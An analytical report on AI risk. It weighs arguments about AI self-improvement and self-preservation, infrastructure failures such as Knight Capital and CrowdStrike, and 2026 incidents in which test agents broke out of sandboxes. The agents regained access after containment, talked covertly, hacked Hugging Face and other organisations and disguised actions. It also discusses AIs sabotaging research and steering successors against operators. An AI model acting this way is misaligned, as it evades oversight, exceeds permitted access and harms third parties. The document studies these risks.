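An AI will not hold back from improving itself if it fails to recognise the danger, or if it can align the improved system to its own goals. Salib's second claim is that most AIs able to improve themselves would recognise the danger before they could remove it. He considers the six orders in which these three abilities could appear and rates how dangerous each order would be to humans.

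| Order of abilities | What the AI would do | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve itself, see the danger, align the result | Improve at first, then stop until it can align the result | Moderate |
| Improve itself, align the result, see the danger | Improve without pausing | High |
| See the danger, improve itself, align the result | Hold back until it can align the result | Low |
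| See the danger, align the result, improve itself | Improve only once it has all three abilities | Low |
| Align the result, see the danger, improve itself | Improve as soon as it can | High |
| Align the result, improve itself, see the danger | Improve as soon as it can | High |

The ratings are not entirely consistent. In both the fourth and fifth rows, the AI already has the other two abilities by the time it can improve itself, so it should behave the same way in both. Yet Salib rates one row low and the other high.

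This matters little to his conclusion, because he thinks the third order is by far the most likely. A system can see the danger once it understands that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expertise in machine learning beyond the current state of the art. Alignment is probably harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned. Humans fit the same pattern, since most can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI, and none has solved alignment.

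Salib also argues that there would be less cause for alarm if alignment were likely to come before self-improvement. Alignment would then have to be easier than improving AI. Humans can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon.

Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". This assumes that a system that understands the danger will act on it. Salib reports that GPT-4 could easily explain the risk of one AI building another, though it was not yet very good at machine-learning research. Models have since taken on much more of that research, and their share could hardly have grown so fast if they regularly refused the work. They may still lack the stable, long-term goals that Salib's argument requires, and so have little to protect, but in that case Omohundro's argument does not apply to them either.

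### Whether AIs could hold back together

Even if all AIs preferred not to improve themselves, competition could push them to do it, much as Salib thinks it pushes human laboratories. Third, he claims that AIs could coordinate more easily than people can. They might show one another their code, exact copies might be able to predict one another's choices, and at first only one or a few systems might be able to improve themselves.

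Showing its code to other AIs would help a system only if they could work out its plans from it. But Salib's first claim relies on AIs being unable to interpret learned goals, and he concedes that reading one another's code may also be hard. Exact copies and small groups of AIs avoid this difficulty, though an agreement among the first few systems could break down as humans built more.

Salib suggests that the AIs might prevent this by sabotaging human research. They could corrupt data, add bugs to code or damage hardware. This might stop an intelligence explosion, but AIs that secretly sabotage laboratories are already partly out of control. They would also need considerable reach to do it.

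### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already made a narrower version of the argument. In his model, stronger agents can take everything that weaker agents hold. A paperclip AI starts with no strength but can spend resources to gain it. Let f(s) be the resources held by humans of strength s, and c(s) the cost of reaching that strength. If the AI can finance each step from what it has already taken, it ends up with everything when, at every level:

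f(s) > c′(s)

Each increase in strength gains an AI more resources than it uses. Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would become stronger than the AI that activated it and take that AI's resources, leaving it unable to make any paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would never activate the specialist.

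Gans's AI would still activate research AIs, because in the model they cannot accumulate power themselves and it can withhold resources from them. It therefore improves itself but avoids creating anything that could seize resources. The distinction between research AIs and AIs that could seize resources is doubtful in practice, since an AI that was very good at computer security research might also be able to take over other people's computers.

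Salib calls the model's assumptions contestable and says his own argument does not rely on them. Gans leaves open whether a single AI could learn to gain power while keeping its original goal. If it could, the takeover would be possible again. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, a plain summary of the model, suggests that the greater risk is a human who gives an AI the goal of acquiring power.

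### Safer changes and worthwhile gambles

An AI might also become much more capable with little risk to its goals. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, distinguishes evolutionary changes, such as learning, extra hardware and new subroutines, from revolutionary ones, such as a new architecture or core algorithm. He thinks revolutionary changes bring most of the gains but evolutionary ones are safer for the AI.

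He counts about 30 kinds of improvement. If each only doubled the system's ability and the gains multiplied, its ability would increase about a billionfold (2^30). Little evidence supports either assumption, and the list includes some risky changes. But even a tiny fraction of that gain would be a serious problem.

Salib considers two of the safer ways an AI could improve itself, copying itself and getting faster hardware. He argues that exact copies would compete if each cared only about its own output, and that large groups can behave in ways no member intended. He concedes that faster hardware would be relatively low-risk for the AI, although people might notice it building a chip factory. These replies are less convincing than his argument about retraining. A stronger objection is that both methods require reach beyond the AI's own computer. As Turchin notes, an AI confined to one computer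 could not upgrade its hardware and would struggle to copy itself.

Deeper changes are also technically awkward. A program that rewrites the code it is running may crash, so Turchin expects an AI to work on a copy. The AI must then restart as the new version or run both versions at once. If it runs both, the older version has to test the newer one and be able to switch it off, but the newer version might resist, or the older one might refuse to be replaced. Testing can also be slow. Confirming that a chess program has improved by 1% takes more than 10,000 games, and Turchin expects the amount of testing needed to grow with a system's complexity.

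He also gives a condition under which an AI trying to take over would decide against repeated self-improvement:

P(takeover without improving) > P(takeover after improving) × P(improvement does not destroy the system)

We can test Salib's argument with the same condition if we count the loss of an AI's goals as destruction. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success as it is and a 90% chance if it improves itself and keeps its goals, but only a 50% chance of keeping them. Improving gives it a 45% chance overall, so it should take the risk. If its chance without improving were 60%, it should not. Salib shows that self-improvement could be dangerous for an AI, but the AI might still prefer it to staying as it is.

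A system with wide reach may have less reason to risk modifying itself than a confined one. Turchin similarly expects young AIs to favour revolutionary changes, because they urgently need an advantage over their creators and rivals, and expects AIs that have already taken over to proceed slowly. An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon also has little to lose. Salib mentions that humans tend to stop running obsolete models, and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It could equally be a reason for them to attempt a risky self-improvement before they are replaced.

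### When the company decides

As long as companies direct the work of improving AI, a model's reluctance matters only if the model refuses the work or deliberately does it badly. A company could probably retrain or replace a model that openly refused. Salib accepts that humans might push AI to superhuman levels without any AI choosing to improve itself. His argument gives decent reason to think unprompted self-modification is less likely than Omohundro supposed, but it barely affects forecasts of automated research.

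*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models favour themselves when asked if an organisation should replace one AI system with another. In some versions the model is the system already in use, and in others it is the proposed replacement. A model that judged only on performance would give the same answer in both roles, so any difference indicates a bias towards itself. This is a sensible way to measure resistance to replacement, but a model that resists replacement might still favour an upgrade to itself.

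*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) comes closer to Salib's question. The experimenters trained models to identify with different things, such as their weights, their goal or their model family, and gave them influence over a successor. The original models almost always left the successor to the operator. Some of the trained variants disobeyed the operator's instruction a little under half the time and made the successor a continuation of themselves. When the variants could choose what went into the successor's training data, they usually favoured their own self-conception.

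The trained variants acted as though they cared what their successor was like, which fits Salib's premise. But they tried to make the successor resemble them, whereas he expects an AI to avoid building one. Because the experimenters deliberately trained these self-conceptions, the results are better evidence of what training can produce than of how ordinary models would behave.

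## How access to financial systems and infrastructure turns failures into large harm

Ordinary software can do enormous harm without improving itself if it controls something many people depend on. Much of the argument that reach is the main danger comes from failures of this kind.

Suppose a bank's AI system misreads an invoice and pays the wrong company. If a clerk has to approve every payment, the mistake will probably go no further. If the system can pay on its own, the bank loses the money, and a fast system could repeat the error thousands of times before anyone notices. If 40 banks use copies of the same model, all 40 may make the mistake on the same morning. Companies that don't get their money may then be unable to pay their own suppliers. This is an example of coupling, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. The damage also depends on whether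 people can undo the mistake. A bank can cancel a pending payment much more easily than it can recover money the recipient has already spent.

A rough formula separates the harm done while a failure continues from the harm done afterwards:

H = hT + dR

T is the time until someone stops the faulty system, and h is the average harm it does per hour until then. R is the time people need to repair the damage, and d is the average harm per hour during the repair. Higher speed and more copies mostly raise h. Coupling raises both h and d, and damage that is hard to reverse makes R longer.

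Two well-documented failures are nearly opposite cases under this formula, and neither required intelligent software. Knight Capital lost a great deal of money because its software ran for 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update fairly quickly, but its customers spent days repairing the damage.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to update one of eight servers. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, settled its case against the firm.

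The servers ran a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. The technician installing it missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

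When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, incoming orders turned on Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer detected when an order was complete. From 212 small customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. Knight lost the $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

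Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error in the hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and Knight's final positions added up to more than 3,000 times that amount. The tool that staff used to monitor risk did not display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

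The program had no way to halt itself when it behaved abnormally, so people had to stop it. They tried to diagnose the fault while the program was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which turned on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. Knight stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

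The damage outside Knight was fairly small. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with a competitor the following year. Knight accounted for about a tenth of US share trading and nearly destroyed itself in under an hour, but the stock market kept working and there was no wider financial crisis.

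### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains how an update to this software crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. The software includes machine-learning models, but the fault was in a separate settings file specifying what behaviour to look for. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program let the file through. When the software loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

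CrowdStrike tested new versions of the main software on its own computers first and released them in stages. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The settings files had neither protection because CrowdStrike designed them to respond quickly to new threats, so even customers who always delayed new versions could receive the faulty file immediately.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that came online later were not affected, but withdrawing it did not repair those that had already crashed. Some of these kept crashing before they could download the correction, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for them. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that staff had to apply the workaround separately on each computer unless they could automate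 it.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) explains that the effects were widespread because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. The public might barely have noticed the same number of crashes spread randomly across the world's home computers. The share of machines that run a piece of software is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do.

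By 29 July, the number of Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software was back to about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was almost complete within 11 days.

CrowdStrike promised to release future settings files in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them. These changes would limit how many computers a mistake reached, though they would not make mistakes less likely. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and noticed the crashes, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

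An AI model that many organisations use through one provider has a similar weakness. A change to the model reaches all of them at once, and a change in its judgement may be harder to notice than a crash.

### Shared models and automated payments in finance

Knight was a single firm, and other traders were willing to take the opposite side of its trades. Financial regulators worry more about errors that many firms make together. In an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. It also warned that AI could encourage traders to take similar positions and behave alike in a crisis. If most of them try to sell at once, few buyers remain and prices can fall much further than after one firm's mistake.

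The committee also considered a trading system that learns that market stress is profitable and acts to cause it. Such a system would not need to be much more capable than today's systems, but it would need enough money and freedom to move prices.

There is some evidence that AI makes trading faster. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund reported that AI-driven exchange-traded funds (ETFs) replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas typical actively managed ETFs took more than a year. But frequent trades are not necessarily correlated, and these funds are a small part of the market, so the finding is weak evidence of how a market dominated by AI would behave in a crisis.

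Dependence on a few AI and cloud providers may be a more immediate problem. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed it among its main concerns in 2024, along with correlated markets, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. A follow-up report in October 2025 found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked much of the data they needed.

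For now, financial firms seem to give AI limited authority. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only about 2% of British firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure is probably out of date. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced services that let AI agents make purchases for customers.

A spending limit on each agent helps, but it does not limit the total. If a million agents with $100 limits all responded to the same misleading advertisement, they could together misspend $100 million. Knight's experience suggests that providers also need an automatic limit on the combined spending of all agents that use the same model. A payment network might still find such a limit hard to apply, because a sudden rise in spending could come from a fault or from the start of the Christmas sales.

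Even a severe failure of this kind would cause mostly financial damage, which governments have considerable power to repair. They can suspend trading, cancel transactions, lend to banks and guarantee deposits. A financial crisis can still cause years of unemployment and political unrest, but it leaves factories, farms and power stations intact.

### Power, telecoms and cloud services

Failures in physical infrastructure can be much harder to reverse. A power company can restore deleted software from a backup, but a replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive. Infrastructure systems also depend closely on each other. Telephone networks need electricity, and engineers need telephones to restore power.

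In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several other countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies advise operators not to rely on language models for safety decisions, to keep people able to intervene, and to make sure the equipment fails safely if the AI goes wrong. These measures would directly address the AI's authority and the reversibility of its actions, though we can't tell from the guidance how many operators follow it.

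Cloud services already depend heavily on automation. In October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of an important database service. Many websites and apps failed for hours, and engineers had to correct the address by hand. As with CrowdStrike, a small error in a shared service affected otherwise unrelated organisations.

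Accidents like these happen without intent, whereas an attacker can choose the targets that would cause the most damage. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran an exercise with members of Congress about a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the simulated attacks on ports, logistics software and shared IT services. Shared services are a sensible target because one successful attack on a common supplier can disrupt many organisations.

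Yet cyberattacks have so far done much less than people expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the policy research organisation RAND, observes that governments have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have almost always used them for tactical purposes. They have rarely had broad, lasting effects. He gives three reasons:

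- Attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do.
- Complicated secrecy rules get in the way of planning and cooperation.
- Sophisticated attacks on a large scale require more experts than attackers can assemble.

Sulmeyer argues that AI agents will significantly expand the strategic potential of cyberattacks, mainly by making up for the shortage of experts. This is plausible. He does not expect AI to ease all three constraints equally, however. The difficulty of predicting an attack's effects could remain a serious constraint. An attacker who cannot tell whether a power cut will last an hour or a month has much the same problem with 10,000 agents as with 100 human hackers. But the agents could make many more attempts, and an attacker who wanted only chaos would not need accurate predictions.

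The severity of the result is much less certain. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* warns that a widespread attack on critical infrastructure could devastate daily life and security. As evidence, it cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded at 73% of expert hacking tasks. These were capture-the-flag exercises, which mostly test whether an attacker can break into a computer. Keeping the electricity off for weeks while engineers try to restore it is a different and probably much harder task.

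The strategic effects Sulmeyer describes would be serious enough to influence a war or force a government to change its policy. They could kill many people by cutting off power to hospitals or clean water to cities. But countries have survived far more destructive wars, so an attack can have these effects without coming close to any of the permanent outcomes.

### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller failures could add up to a permanent catastrophe. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.

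In the decisive version of AI catastrophe, a superintelligent system causes a sudden, overwhelming disaster. In the accumulative version, many less capable systems cause limited disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission has a negligible effect but the total effect may be irreversible.

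Reach matters in both versions. Kasirzadeh's superintelligence can spread its effects rapidly because the world's infrastructure is closely connected to it. The weaker systems each affect only certain areas, such as labour markets or the news, and the danger comes from how their effects combine.

She illustrates the accumulative version with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has damaged public debate, surveillance has reduced trust in governments, insecure household devices have given criminals powerful networks of hijacked machines, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse and riots spread. Public distrust and social divisions make it harder to restore order. Governments are too overwhelmed by emergencies at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow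 into larger wars.

In the formula, the earlier damage makes R longer. A blackout that engineers could fix in a week might last for months if the government could not pay them, the public did not believe official instructions and neighbouring countries refused to send equipment. This is the most convincing part of the argument and a reason not to judge each AI failure in isolation.

However, the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario is caused by a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Someone would also have to organise it. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, but her scenario shows only that small failures could make a very large attack worse.

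Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or permanent decline. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread, but poor evidence that societies cannot recover, since they did recover, and the same connections helped them share research and distribute vaccines.

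Kasirzadeh's theory is also hard to test. It predicts collapse once the damage passes certain thresholds, but she leaves estimating those thresholds to other research. Without estimates, nobody can tell whether a series of failures is bringing society closer to collapse or prompting it to become more resilient. She suggests monitoring and computer simulations, which might eventually help.

Another slow process could cause harm without any collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems could fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions could prosper with less regard for what people want. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or breaking a rule. People would also find the problem harder to correct, because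 a company that no longer needed workers could still use its wealth to influence the laws that govern it.

Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Many of their governments depend little on taxing their citizens and are not very accountable to them. Norway is an exception, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that people can keep their influence even when the state does not need their labour, but that the institutions that protect it may be hard to build afterwards.

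Gradual disempowerment is the clearest way AI's reach over infrastructure could lead to a permanent outcome without a disaster first. But the systems would have to be good enough to replace most human workers, including those who run and defend the state. A mediocre system could not do this, even with access to a critical payment network.

### Systems that become too useful to switch off

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people probably would not notice such a process and withdraw the systems' access. It claims that superintelligent systems will not have to seize infrastructure because people will already have given them control of it. MIRI campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, but it published the essay as the view of one author.

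Its first argument is that firms that insist on understanding their AI systems would lose to competitors that don't. Suppose two investment firms have equally good AI systems. One has a team that examines every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. If the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm can make far more trades and will earn much more money.

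The argument works only while the system remains reliable. Knight also let its software trade without checking each order, and it nearly went bankrupt when the software failed. Firms can keep some control without examining every trade. An automatic limit on Knight's total position would have slowed ordinary trading very little. The pressure MIRI describes is real, but it gives firms more reason to drop slow human review than to drop automatic limits.

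A limit of that kind would catch a large, obvious error like Knight's, but it would be much less useful against a capable system that deliberately stayed below it. The essay is about systems of the second kind. It assumes they will develop goals incompatible with human survival and leaves aside how they would improve or acquire those goals. It therefore argues how a dangerous system would get its reach, but does not show that reach would make an otherwise harmless system dangerous.

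MIRI's second argument is that removing an AI does harm once people depend on it. If a hospital used AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing the AI would mean letting 100 more people die every week. Each further improvement would increase the harm from removing it. In the formula, switching off a faulty system shortens T, but if people depend on the system, its absence adds to the damage. This is a strong point, and it gives organisations a reason to maintain a working alternative, such as staff who still know how to do the job.

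Finally, MIRI doubts that governments could agree on a general shutdown. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would be expensive and dangerous, and people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. MIRI grants that survival is a stronger motive than a tribute, but argues that a threat motivates people only if they agree it exists, and that experts would probably disagree about AI until it was too late.

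The response to COVID-19 is a better comparison. In 2020 many governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks, at enormous cost and without any world authority telling them to. This is strong evidence that societies sometimes accept large losses to avoid a greater danger. But the governments acted after people had begun to die in large numbers, and some acted much later than others. A delay of several weeks might be acceptable when dealing with a faulty payment system, but it could be fatal if an adversary used the time to prepare.

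An ordinary fault would also rarely require a general shutdown. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes without asking any government. Most AI failures would similarly involve one model or provider, and the provider would have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem.

### Whether societies would repair the damage in time

Organisations have recovered from the great majority of past software failures and cyberattacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says the effects of cyber capabilities are typically low-impact and reversible. It adds that cyber conflict moves at network speed in individual engagements but more slowly at the strategic level. Defenders therefore usually have time to restore their systems and learn from an attack before its effects become decisive.

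Firms may still learn too little from smaller failures. Ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk accidentally used test data in the real market. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. An SEC rule already required Knight to control such risks, and the firm's own compliance review had concluded that it did what the rule required. A regulation's existence is therefore weak evidence that the danger it addresses is under control.

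Past recoveries may also be a poor guide to larger failures. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They recommend that one group invent detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance specialists separately estimate how likely and costly each would be. This is a sensible way to avoid assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. Inventing a scenario does not make it likely, however, and the same process could lower estimates based on a frightening but implausible story.

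Reversible damage becomes lasting most directly when new damage arrives faster than people can repair the old. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that AI-driven cyber campaigns could cause damage that quickly. If an attacker disables d machines a day and defenders can restore r, the number out of service grows by d − r every day while d is larger than r.

After the CrowdStrike failure, organisations restored around 800,000 computers a day on average, which gives a rough idea of m. If an attacker disabled a million a day, the number out of service would grow by 200,000 a day and pass 8.5 million after about six weeks. Sustaining that rate would be very difficult, because defenders would disconnect vulnerable machines, close the weaknesses that the attacker had used and probably get faster at repairs. But an attack might also be slower to fix than the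 CrowdStrike fault, which was the same on every machine, with nobody working against the repairs.

To stay ahead of defenders, an attacker would have to keep finding new weaknesses and respond to what the defenders did. Accidents and badly designed trading programs cannot do this, but a group of capable AI agents might, especially if they could copy themselves to new computers as defenders cleaned up the old ones. The danger would then come from the agents' ability as well as their reach, because they would be using that ability to keep their access.

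*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week into the crisis, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. The delay was part of the scenario, so it does not show how long identification would really take. But it points to a weakness in the assumption that people would withdraw a system's access, since they would first have to know which system was attacking them and where it was running.

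According to an earlier RAND report on threats to US infrastructure, attacks would also quickly strain national defence resources, forcing officials to decide which problems to deal with first. A country that could repair its power grid, its ports or its telephone network alone within a month might need far longer to repair all three together.

Even so, a permanent collapse would take much more than a long blackout. MIRI puts the death toll of the 2021 Texas grid failure at about 700, well above the state's official count of 246, yet Texas recovered. A failure across a whole continent could kill far more people, but the collapse would be permanent only if the survivors could not rebuild for generations, even with much of the world's knowledge and equipment and probably help from regions that had escaped the worst. None of the accidents described here comes close to this. To make a collapse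 permanent, an attack would have to destroy physical equipment on an enormous scale, trigger something worse such as a nuclear war, or continue against everyone who tried to rebuild.

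## How AI systems have gained access they were not given

Knight Capital's trading program did its damage using access that Knight had given it. If AI systems had only the access that people chose to give them, careful owners could limit the danger by connecting them to less. In 2026, however, AI agents repeatedly got into computers that nobody had authorised them to use. Some broke through barriers, and others used access that somebody had left open. The better a system is at breaking through barriers, the more its reach depends on its own ability.

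### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

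OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software with a specified weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, or "flag". OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

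METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tests with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal server, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

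Many of the agents on this message board had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. The agents soon found other ways to produce the correct flags. But after reading about ExploitGym online, they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program. OpenAI's version did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

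The agents did a fair amount of damage in pursuit of a minor goal. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application on Modal, another cloud service, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found the agents through an internal security alert on 19 July. The next day it linked them to the breach at Hugging Face and began to contain them.

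The best evidence that the agents' ability mattered comes from the weeks before the attack, when they regained access that OpenAI had removed. Agents had reached the internet in late May and taken administrator control of the shared server in late June. On 5 July OpenAI took that server offline, then withdrew credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the server. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had created a new message board and found another way onto the internet.

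Human mistakes also contributed to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw that an agent was using the first message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. If OpenAI had noticed and acted on these warnings, it would probably have prevented the attack, even with equally capable agents.

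OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and contacted one another without permission. OpenAI says the training reinforced the probing and may have made the model more likely to try similar things later. If so, poor isolation during training helped make the model harder to contain.

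Some agents refused to take part, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but continued when a fellow agent posted "GO". By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents using the message board had joined the attack.

These numbers are approximate. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one of its actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI also supplied the data, so its account and METR's are not fully independent.

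### Access that testers left open

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were trying to find a flag on a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

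| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which gave it a way into a security company | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
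| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These models needed much less skill than OpenAI's agents, because their access to the internet was open and they got into the organisations by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how they began, although Anthropic has an interest in seeing them that way and accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it should have.

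Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Most of the runs probably never came across a real system, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model would attack one that it did come across. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a simulated hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

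In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

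Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in what must have been nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. This large difference may exaggerate how often Mythos 5 would behave this way by itself. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left online. In some runs the instructions also led agents to believe, wrongly, that they had to go beyond the challenge to solve it. But agents sometimes went beyond it even when they had everything they needed.

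Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the attempts the two described had succeeded.

### Government websites and ordinary use

OpenAI's agents also got into government systems. On 18 June an unreleased model breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed non-public statistics. According to the company's account in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and accessed no personal health records.

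OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says emails and texts also show delays and worries in Canberra.

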